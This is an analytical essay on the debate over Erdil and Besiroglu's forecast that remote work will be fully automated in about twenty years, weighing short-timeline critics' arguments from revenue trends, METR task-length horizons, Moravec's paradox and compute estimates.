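# Short-timelines critiques of Erdil and Besiroglu's multi-decade AGI forecast

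## The long forecast of 2025 and the people who disputed it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. In April 2025, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that it was probably about twenty years away. They had just left Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI and that Besiroglu co-founded. Much of the AI industry expected AGI within a few years, and several forecasters who shared that expectation wrote replies. Both sides had read largely the same papers and figures on chips, revenue and test results, but they disagreed about which figures matter and what follows from them.

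"AGI" is a loose term, so the disputants mostly argue about a narrower milestone, the full automation of remote work. To reach it, AI must be able to do every task that a person can do through a computer, but no physical work. An AI that could do 95% of what an accountant does would still fall short.

Forecasters usually give a median date for such a milestone, the date by which they think it is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose median is 2045 still sees a 50% chance of an earlier date and may, as Erdil does, give a fair chance to a much earlier one.

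### The podcast and the essay

On 17 April 2025 Dwarkesh Patel released a podcast interview of about three hours with Erdil and Besiroglu. He asked when they expected a "drop-in" replacement for a remote worker, and Erdil said around 2045. Besiroglu asked whether the question was about most remote tasks or all of them, and Erdil said his answer covered "literally everything". On that definition, Besiroglu told Patel to move Erdil's date five years earlier, or to cut the remaining time by 20%, which puts his own date at 2040 or 2041. The episode's opening chapter is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", and Patel at one point mentions another 30 years, but neither guest gave a date that late.

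Nine days later, Epoch's newsletter published *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), which Erdil wrote alone. In it he repeats the median of roughly 20 years and adds a 30% chance that remote work will be fully automated within ten. He gives three main reasons. First, sensible extrapolations of trends in AI's economic impact point to about a decade, and he expects those trends to slow. Second, he doubts that AI could suddenly speed up its own development by improving software alone, because research also needs real-world data and computing power for experiments. Third, he thinks people misjudge how fast and cheap AI workers will be because they generalise from narrow tasks such as coding, at which machines have an unusual advantage.

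Erdil accepts that a software speed-up is possible, and gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress runs ten times faster for at least a few months in a row while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubles. He calls his own arguments against this "not very strong", and says that if they fail, such a speed-up is about as likely as not. Together, these estimates imply roughly a one-in-five chance that his arguments are wrong, which is modest confidence in a claim that so much of the forecast depends on.

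Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to matter a great deal, despite their long timelines. On the podcast they defended the prospect of economic growth above 30% a year once automation is broad, and Erdil's essay describes such a wide economic acceleration as quite plausible. They reject the usual account of how it starts. Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Mechanical power did surge, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities, and growth needed all of them. On this view, AI has to spread through much of the economy before chips, data and research can grow rapidly, so the acceleration cannot bring the date of full automation forward by much.

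Erdil's twenty-year forecast was long only by the standards of his field, where Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was then speaking of two or three years. Erdil points out that economists such as William Nordhaus think AI may need more than a century to reach this level, and that most of the public would find twenty years aggressive.

Erdil's forecast had also been longer. In November 2023 he took part in a written dialogue, *AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues), with Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI. Asked how many years it would be until AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely, Kokotajlo gave a median of 4, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

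About a year and a half later, Erdil revisited that dialogue with his Epoch colleague Matthew Barnett and put his median for remote work at 30 years. He said he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and, more importantly to him, about the revenue of the leading companies. Barnett questioned the pattern of his revisions, because if every revision goes in the same direction, the next one is predictable and a consistent forecaster should make it now. Erdil replied that he had not revised often enough for anyone to infer a bias. That was reasonable at the time, but it has become harder to maintain, since the April 2025 figure of 20 years was shorter again and by November 2026 Erdil's median was 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

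### The critics

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have the most direct stake in the argument. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that appeared shortly before the podcast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the scenario as one in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, during 2027. Erdil's essay names *AI 2027* as an example of the short timelines that his field had come to treat as a default. Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded the scenario against events, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) sets out a plan to revise the group's dates regularly.

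In the online discussion of Erdil's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that Erdil leaves out AI that is both much faster and much smarter than any human. He thinks such AI would speed up many fields well before AI had taken over ordinary office work. Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI and computing power in the same circles, disputed the assumption that AI has to grow through human industry. His example is engineered organisms that double their mass every few days and then assemble into robots. This is by far the most speculative of the criticisms, and it depends on biological simulations that nobody knows how to build.

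Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a newsletter as thezvi, went through the podcast almost claim by claim in *You Better Mechanize*. He describes the result as largely a collection of "mini-rants", with some objections worked out in detail and others only a line of exasperation. He repeatedly complains that the guests seem to give AI little credit for doing 90% or even 98% of a job while people do the rest. If most of the economic and scientific effect arrives with the first 90%, even a correct date for the "literally everything" milestone is a poor guide to when the world changes.

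Mowshowitz also reports that Erdil and Besiroglu expect no superintelligence until 2045. They had given that date, or one a few years earlier, for AI that could do remote work, and Besiroglu then questioned whether superintelligence is a useful concept. The mistake is understandable, because Mowshowitz thinks an AI able to do all remote work would probably lead to superintelligence soon afterwards. But it shows how easily the two sides attach the same date to different events.

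### Patel and Mechanize

Many of the best-known objections to Erdil and Besiroglu come from Patel's episode, but a good number of them are other people's. Patel had recently interviewed Kokotajlo and the writer Scott Alexander about *AI 2027*. He cited a survey in which Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how they would fare with a thirtieth of their computing power, and he relayed Alexander's explanation of why language models had made so few discoveries. He took from Leopold Aschenbrenner, another advocate of short timelines, the idea that current models are already small general intelligences that their makers have yet to "unhobble" by giving them the right tools, context and training. He pressed these points hard, but pressing a guest is an interviewer's job, and he told the two men that he appreciated hearing a different conclusion from people who took the same evidence seriously. By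 November 2026 Patel was saying that he too had argued that superintelligence would arrive soon.

He was also an investor in his guests' company, as he disclosed in the episode notes. Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett founded Mechanize in April 2025 to build simulated workplaces in which AI systems could learn to do people's jobs. Their launch announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, states the aim as "the full automation of the economy" and puts the wages at stake at about $60 trillion a year worldwide. It describes AI at the time as unreliable and bad at handling long contexts, acting independently, combining text with images and other media, and carrying out long plans. Erdil's essay cites much the same weaknesses to explain why automation will take decades.

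So the founders were selling a remedy for the weaknesses on which their forecast relied. That is a reason to look closely at their evidence, but a weak reason to think that the business shaped the forecast. Erdil's median forecast was 40 years in 2023, before the company existed, and he has since moved towards shorter timelines. The long forecast did not put off buyers either. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported in August 2026 that talks were under way over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. By September Google had hired Besiroglu and more than ten Mechanize engineers, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026). Erdil now works at Google DeepMind as well.

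Several people concerned with AI safety had attacked Mechanize at its launch, among them Jan Kulveit, Anthony Aguirre and Richard Ngo. Ngo objected that researchers who had built public measurements of AI were now using that experience to speed AI up. Mowshowitz sees the disagreement over Mechanize as largely a disagreement about when superintelligence will arrive. If it is far off, automating ordinary work sooner mainly brings the benefits sooner, but if it is near, doing so leaves less time to prepare for something dangerous. He wrote that the founders' decision to start the company was easy to understand given their beliefs.

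### How far apart the numbers are

Lifland gave the clearest measure of the gap in a comment on Erdil's essay. Erdil puts the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at 30%, and Lifland puts it at 65–70%. Lifland took this to mean that the two were "not actually far off", and thought that both figures justify quite similar actions. That is a generous reading, because Lifland's odds of about 2 to 1 are between four and six times Erdil's odds of 3 to 7. But he has a point about action, since a government or company that took a 30% chance of this within a decade seriously would already have a great deal to do.

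The two forecasts differ more over a shorter period. Lifland put the chance of AGI within three years at about 25–30% and guessed that Erdil's figure might be very low. Erdil's essay contains no three-year estimate, but it is consistent with that guess. He says the popular case for timelines much shorter than ten years depends on a sudden software-driven acceleration, and he puts the chance of such an event at about 10% over the whole decade.

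Lifland's forecast is also weighted towards the early years, with about two fifths of his ten-year probability in the first three, because he expected the growth of computing power and research effort to slow around 2029 if AGI, or something close to it, had not arrived by then. He and Erdil therefore agree that the inputs to AI progress cannot keep growing at the recent rate, but Lifland thinks AGI has a good chance of arriving before that growth slows.

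Even so, Lifland guessed that settling the dates mattered less than settling the disagreements over how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it (takeoff) and how hard it would be to get AI systems to pursue what people intend (alignment).

Another reader replied that medians of five and twenty years call for different plans. Over twenty years, politics has far more opportunity to affect whether anyone builds AGI. The longer period also suits alignment research in which each result depends on the last, so hiring more people does not shorten the sequence. Such research is close to pointless if AGI is five years away but may be the best choice if it is twenty. This seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Lifland said, since his remark about similar actions compared two probabilities for the same ten years, not two medians.

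The same reader noted that Erdil's essay already argues against a very fast takeoff. The date of AGI and the speed of takeoff are hard to separate. When Patel asked how likely a software-driven runaway would be if AGI did arrive in 2027, Besiroglu answered "quite high," reasoning that so early a date would leave little time to add computing power, so most of the progress would have to come from better software.

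## Extrapolating revenue or extrapolating task length

Much of the case for short timelines rests on the often unstated extrapolation that because AI has improved a great deal in five years, the remaining distance must be small. Erdil asks which trend people are extrapolating. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and nobody knows how impressive AI would have to seem before it could do every remote job. He prefers to extrapolate revenue, especially Nvidia's, because the chip maker reports every quarter and sells to AI companies, large technology firms and other buyers of data-centre chips. His critics mostly put more trust in the length of the tasks AI can complete.

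### Erdil's revenue curve

A revenue trend gives a date for the automation of remote work only if we know how much revenue would count as automation. Erdil bases that level on wages. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, so Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year for such work. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so he multiplies by four to get roughly $30 trillion, then cuts this to $20 trillion because remote-capable jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

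Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. Reaching $20 trillion from there takes between seven and eight doublings, or seven to eight years at roughly one doubling a year. But Erdil points out that since early 2023 Nvidia's growth had looked more like a straight line, with each quarter adding about $20 billion to annualised revenue. At that rate, $80 billion a year, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. He thinks 250 years is clearly too pessimistic and settles on a curve between the two. On his curve, the percentage growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with 50% when revenue grows in a straight line.

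The effect is large because it compounds. Seven doublings at one year each take seven years. If each takes 1/0.7 times as long as the last, the second takes 1.4 years, the third 2.0 and the seventh 8.5, for a total of 26 years. The same sum for other rates of slowdown, again starting from a doubling that takes one year, gives:

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years for seven doublings | Length of the seventh, in years |
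|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 15.1 | 3.8 |
| 25% | 19.5 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 26.0 | 8.5 |

Erdil writes that the exact figure of 30% affects the date but not the multi-decade conclusion, which he says would follow from any slowdown. The table contradicts this, since a slowdown of 10% per doubling gives about ten years, and his median of twenty years requires about 25%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly growth slows, and his evidence on that is Nvidia's recent quarters, a general expectation that such fast growth slows, and a comparison with the dotcom boom.

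In that comparison, the revenue of internet companies worldwide doubled every year on average between 1990 and 2000, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth then slowed tenfold, and Erdil counts at most two further doublings, after inflation, in the quarter-century since. This is a good reason not to assume that a new industry will keep doubling every year. It is weaker support for his particular curve, because internet revenue growth slowed abruptly after ten doublings rather than by a steady fraction with each doubling.

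### Greenblatt's version

Greenblatt does not much like forecasting from revenue, but he answered Erdil with a revenue calculation. He forecast when AI would account for 20% of US GDP, or about $6 trillion, and thought that a naive extrapolation would put the full automation of remote work at around the same time. He estimated that AI companies would take in about $20 billion in 2025, half of it in the US, and their revenue had roughly tripled each year for two and a half years. He also assumed that AI adds ten times as much to GDP as AI companies collect, because customers keep most of the value, so US revenue would need to reach only $600 billion. If that revenue tripled each year, it would grow from $10 billion to $600 billion in a little under four years, which led him to early or mid-2029.

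The tenfold multiplier is a guess, and Greenblatt says that three or five would also be defensible and would add at most a year to his forecast. Dropping it would add only about two years, because revenue that triples annually quickly makes up for a tenfold error. The same error would add far more time on Erdil's curve. $600 billion is about five doublings short of $20 trillion, and the last five of his seven doublings take more than 23 of the 26 years. If something like $600 billion were enough, even a curve that slows by 30% per doubling would get there within about four years of 2025, although Greenblatt counts the revenue of AI companies in the US and Erdil counts Nvidia's. The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal, but mainly to someone who already expects a slowdown.

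Greenblatt expects less of a slowdown in revenue growth than Erdil does. Revenue growth in most industries slows as a product fills its market, but he thinks AI revenue has grown mostly because the technology keeps improving. He sees no particular reason for that to stop until investment and chip production run short, perhaps around 2029. He also thinks growth could speed up, since more useful systems attract more customers and AI might help companies adopt it. He gave a roughly 35% chance that AI revenue would grow at least exponentially all the way to 20% of US GDP before 2030.

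Still, he agrees with Lifland that extrapolating revenue probably doesn't address the main disagreement. It can show that drastic change within four years is plausible, but it cannot rule out a median far in the future, because growth might slow at any point. This seems right, since whether the slowdown per doubling is 10% or 30% depends on what AI will be able to do next, and past revenue contains little information about that.

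On the podcast, Erdil observed that AI had automated only a very small fraction of the economy, and that anyone who extrapolated that fraction would conclude that full automation was centuries away. Mowshowitz compares this to pointing out how few Covid cases there were in February 2020. A small share is what one would see early in exponential growth, so it is not evidence against such growth. This is correct as a general point, but it does little to weaken Erdil's position, because he rejected the centuries-long forecast when he raised it. Epidemics also slow down eventually, as Mowshowitz allows when he calls the trend "an exponential or s-curve".

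### The length of tasks

During the episode, Patel also brought up a finding from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the length of the tasks AI can do was doubling about every seven months. He told his guests that if this trend continued, AI could be doing tasks by 2030 that take people a month or a year.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and calls it the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its hundred-odd tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a person, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

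The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI works on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

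If the horizon was one hour in spring 2025, it would have to double 7.3 times to reach a working month of about 160 hours. At seven months per doubling, that would take 51 months, until mid-2029, much as Patel said. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take until 2031. If the doubling time were four months, AI would reach the working month in autumn 2027.

Erdil objected to the tasks. For its evaluations, METR needs compact, closed problems with a clear score. His example was a task in which the agent has to repair a model with a scrambled component until it regains most of its original performance. He said that AI researchers do not spend their days on such problems. A person who did well on them would probably make a good researcher, because in people these skills come with many others that AI may lack.

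METR accepts most of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and says they suit a new hire or a freelancer with no background knowledge of the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its original research, and substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. But METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different absolute levels. If horizons on messy work are ten times shorter but grow at the same rate, messy work is 3.3 doublings behind, which is about two years at the old pace and one at a four-month pace. Erdil's objection supports a forecast of decades only if the gap keeps widening.

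### Task length in late 2026

Horizons have grown much faster than the trend Patel cited. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, compared with 165 on the old set. That same month Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by early March. She did not take the number literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly every task in the test. In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

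METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If it doubled every seven months, a horizon of one hour in spring 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026.

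The same update gave Erdil's objection some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, Erdil's former employer, tested six models on its own work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

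It is harder to say whether the gap is widening. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and that this difference is not growing rapidly. At the current pace, a factor of three amounts to a delay of only about six months. But on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, horizons seem to be about twenty times longer than on METR's tests, while Redwood had expected them to be about four times longer. Horizon length evidently depends heavily on how easily someone can check the result.

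Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap. He uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI to find the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The length implied by extrapolating METR's results is 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. If the gap stayed at 33, it would amount to a lag of about a year and a half. But Naam says it grew between June and October 2026, as Erdil would predict. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam estimates METR horizons from models' scores on a broader index of capabilities. Even so, his comparison is the best evidence so far that progress on clean tasks overstates progress on ordinary work.

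### Revenue in late 2026

Revenue has also grown faster than the 2025 extrapolations predicted, at least at one company. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, a November 2026 Fortune report. That is an annual rate of $68 billion, while Greenblatt's tripling would have given about $60 billion in 2026 for all AI companies combined.

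The slowdown that Erdil expects may also have begun. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in one quarter, down from about 144% in the quarter before. Its growth rate fell by more than half while revenue less than doubled, a much steeper decline than the 30% on his curve. One quarter does not establish a trend, especially after such an exceptional one, and growth of 47% a quarter still more than quadruples revenue in a year. A single company can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, which is one reason to prefer Nvidia's sales as a measure of the whole industry.

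Besiroglu told Patel that he would not be greatly surprised if OpenAI's revenue reached $100 billion a year, but that $500 billion would lead him to update his views "quite a lot". Patel objected that if people pay $100 billion for a system, it must be accomplishing somebody's goals. Erdil answered that people pay trillions for oil, and Mowshowitz replied that oil was rather transformative. Besiroglu was speaking of OpenAI, but his reasoning applies equally to any company that sells AI. If Anthropic kept growing at 47% a quarter, it would reach an annual rate of $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $500 billion around the start of 2028. By Besiroglu's standard, revenue so far is no reason to abandon a long forecast, but it may soon become one.

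Productivity figures are much less dramatic. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

If half of Anthropic's revenue comes from the US and the economy gains ten times as much, based on Greenblatt's multiplier, the gain is about $340 billion a year, or a little over 1% of GDP. Most of it would have arrived within the past year, and other AI companies would add to it. Ordinary fluctuations could still mask an effect of that size, but the weak productivity figures are mild evidence against a multiplier as high as ten. The evidence will be stronger if revenue multiplies again and productivity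 does not respond.

### How the forecasters revised their dates

The *AI 2027* team at first lengthened its forecasts. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By January 2026, their medians were December 2030 and January 2035. Kokotajlo thought events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, and later cited early results from the new AI Futures Model.

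That model originally used METR's time horizons to predict the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI dates moved about a year and a half earlier. New METR measurements had persuaded them that horizons were doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80%-reliability horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

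The size of that cut shows the method's weakness, which is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. The AI Futures Project cited this uncertainty, and disagreement over whether the horizon trend would steepen, as reasons for adding two other measures in August. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put it at 2, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

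The other addition was revenue. Lifland had earlier resisted using it for much the same reasons that lead Erdil to a long forecast: the growth of young companies usually slows, and nobody can say when without considering what AI will be able to do. The August model partly addresses this objection by tying revenue to AI capability rather than to the date. It uses the leading AI developer's revenue instead of Nvidia's, and it allows for some slowdown, with median growth of fivefold to sevenfold a year after several years of tenfold growth at Anthropic. The third quarter's 47% growth, annualized, is slightly below that range.

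All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards the answer they expected.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger revision on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to Erdil's milestone, would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large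 by November.

So either METR's estimate is too high or the model was badly wrong, and the group mostly concluded that the model was wrong. Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, which is a wide range for a revision of this size to depend on.

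The group's dates have moved later and then earlier, so Barnett's complaint that Erdil always revises in the same direction does not apply to the group. A 65% chance before 2028 implies an earlier median than Kokotajlo held when *AI 2027* appeared, although since August the group's forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Over the same nineteen months, Erdil's median moved five years earlier, to 2040.

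## How much AI has left to learn, and how fast and cheap AI workers will be

How soon growth slows depends partly on how much AI still has to learn. Besiroglu tried to estimate this by counting the large abilities AI had already gained. He told Patel that over the previous ten years, AI had gained one about every three years. It learned to play complex games such as Go and Dota, then to use language well, then to reason abstractly, write code and do mathematics. Over the same period, the compute used to train the largest models grew tenfold nine or ten times, so each ability came with roughly a thousandfold increase in compute.

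Besiroglu thought a remote worker might need a few more such abilities: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images and other media as fully as a person does. At a rate of one every three years, AI would have all three in about nine years. But he expected only three or four more tenfold increases in compute before data centres, power supply and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. If each ability takes a thousandfold increase, that is enough for only one of the three. The longer timeline therefore depends on the assumption that new abilities require more compute.

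Mowshowitz disputes that assumption, arguing that better algorithms are quickly increasing what each unit of compute can do. He adds that new training methods and better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it on track, are already making models coherent over long tasks. Besiroglu himself estimated that a given level of ability became perhaps a hundred times cheaper to run between OpenAI's original GPT-4 and its GPT-4o. Erdil answers that most important software innovations seem to work only at large scale, so they cannot substitute for more chips indefinitely.

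### Whether the missing abilities will be cheap to add

Patel himself objected that recent abilities had taken very little extra compute. Turning a model trained on internet text into a competent chatbot took about 1% more, and teaching it to reason also took a small fraction of the total. He asked why teaching a model to act independently on a computer should be any different.

Besiroglu answered that such steps look easy only in hindsight. Building a reasoning model in 2015 would have required tens of thousands of chips, tens of trillions of words and word fragments of training text, and ways to make it fast enough to be useful. Patel replied that researchers in 2015 had nothing to build on, whereas now they have capable language models. Erdil was not convinced, because AlphaZero, which taught itself board games from scratch, had also looked like a foundation for something broader but did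 not work very well when people tried to apply it to mathematics.

Mowshowitz thinks Besiroglu's argument supports the case for short timelines, since it describes problems that looked insurmountable and then were solved as tools improved. Besiroglu had also suggested that in three to five years people might look back on agency as fairly simple. Mowshowitz asks what would happen if you combined a truly competent agent with everything AI could already do. That is a fair challenge to a 2040 date, although Besiroglu offered the three to five years only as a possibility.

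Events since then support Patel's view on at least one of the missing abilities. In about a year and a half, AI went from doing software tasks that take a person an hour to doing ones that take a working week. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew from 386,000 H100 equivalents (multiples of one Nvidia H100 chip) at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If it quadrupled again in 2026, the increase over two years would be about eighteenfold. A single training run can use a growing share of that compute, but hardly enough to bring the increase to a thousandfold. However, AI's improvement on long tasks is clearest where the work is easy to check, and Besiroglu asked for coherence on tasks of every kind.

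### Jobs as bundles of tasks

When Patel suggested that AI was almost able to do remote work, Erdil said it could not even book a flight properly. He expected AI to manage this by the end of 2025 but thought it would matter little, because even travel agents spend only a small part of their time booking things. He thought people with short timelines reduce a job to its most visible task and so underestimate how many abilities the job requires.

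Mowshowitz suggests that AI's abilities at these tasks may be highly correlated, so that a system good at some will soon be good at most. Even if AI did only 90% of the work in an office of ten, the office would need only one person to do the rest.

He then had OpenAI's o3 model divide a travel agent's job into six parts and made his own estimates for each. He thought AI could already draw out a customer's preferences, and would be able to handle travel data and find good options by the end of 2025. He expected it to handle payments and paperwork by 2026 at the latest. He thought AI would have an advantage in helping customers when plans go wrong, because it can work around the clock. In negotiation, the sixth part, he thought a hotel concierge might refuse to deal with an AI.

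These were guesses about a job that Mowshowitz does not do. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a writer at Epoch AI tried the same exercise on his own job. Claude Code quickly built a working web page for a complicated economic model, but many of the numbers were wrong. Another Claude model drafted an article, and after giving the model about forty comments, he would still rather have rewritten the article from scratch.

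The AI tools did worst on the dullest task, moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and Epoch's website, which takes him about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text and ended up reading the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

AI's abilities are less correlated than Mowshowitz assumed. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, though both double roughly twice a year. That gap is between five and seven doublings, or about three years. This supports Erdil's claim that jobs contain unexpected obstacles, but a three-year lag is much shorter than his forecast requires.

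The writer thinks that once AI can do these tasks, he will spend his time on others. For example, if AI learns to prepare good podcast questions, the hard part becomes asking good follow-ups. Even so, he expects AI to do large chunks of his current work by 2029 and to take over the job a handful of years later.

### Moravec's paradox

Erdil and Besiroglu explain this unevenness with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and vice versa. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

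His explanation starts from the human genome, which holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections of a brain hold perhaps 100 terabytes. The genome is too small for evolution to have written skills directly into the brain, so evolution must have improved the brain's design and how it learns. It had the most time to do this for abilities that are ancient and valuable for survival, such as sight and movement. Nearly everyone is good at these, so they seem easy. Chess and mathematics are too recent for evolution to have done much for them, and they seem hard because people differ enormously in how good they are at them.

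On the podcast, Besiroglu used the paradox to discount AI's most impressive results. A person who wins programming contests is usually a good engineer, but the AI model that was then perhaps best at contest problems was not the best at helping people write code.

What the paradox predicts about agency is less clear. Patel argued that long-term planning separates people from other animals, so it must have evolved recently and AI should acquire it soon. Erdil replied that animals already pursue long-term goals, and that an AI with animals' abilities might already be AGI. He thinks people pulled ahead because language and culture gave them far better material to learn from. Mowshowitz finds this absurd, and adds that if culture made the difference, AI has an unlimited supply of it. Neither side offered a way to measure how old planning is, so the paradox can support either forecast on this point.

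Erdil's own list of what AI would automate early also fits awkwardly with a date of 2045. It includes software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and science (including AI research), novels and music, and much of senior management. Nearly all of this is remote work. He expected automation to take longer for car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, whose work is physical. The paradox can delay the automation of remote work only if office jobs also require a good deal of perception and something like dexterity. Epoch AI's agents had trouble with menus and cursors, which suggests that some office jobs do.

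The paradox may also be partly an illusion. Mowshowitz says people notice the surprising cases and overlook the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further. The Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) reports his view that the paradox reflects the values of AI technologists more than it states a fact. Erdil partly agrees with Mowshowitz, since he rejects the idea that how hard a task is for people is unrelated to how hard it is for AI.

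### How much compute AI workers will need

Erdil infers from the paradox that AI will become slower and more expensive as its work becomes messier. He writes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research OpenAI's Deep Research does. Reasoning models and agents generate a lot of text for each answer or action, which takes time and compute. Epoch AI's publishing test fits this pattern, because the agents were extremely slow as well as unreliable.

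He therefore assumes that AI will at first need at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaces, and estimates when the world could afford that much. If chips keep improving at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in twenty years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year, or roughly 10²⁶ per second. Erdil estimates that one brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so matching the brains of all eight billion people would take about 10²⁵ per second, a tenth of that amount.

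Erdil's 2024 essay gives a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ for one brain, but his choice of threshold matters more than this uncertainty. He says AI needs as much compute as the people who now do remote work, but his threshold counts the brains of everyone in the world. If 800 million people do such work for 40 hours a week, that is equivalent to about 190 million brains working around the clock, roughly a fortieth of his threshold.

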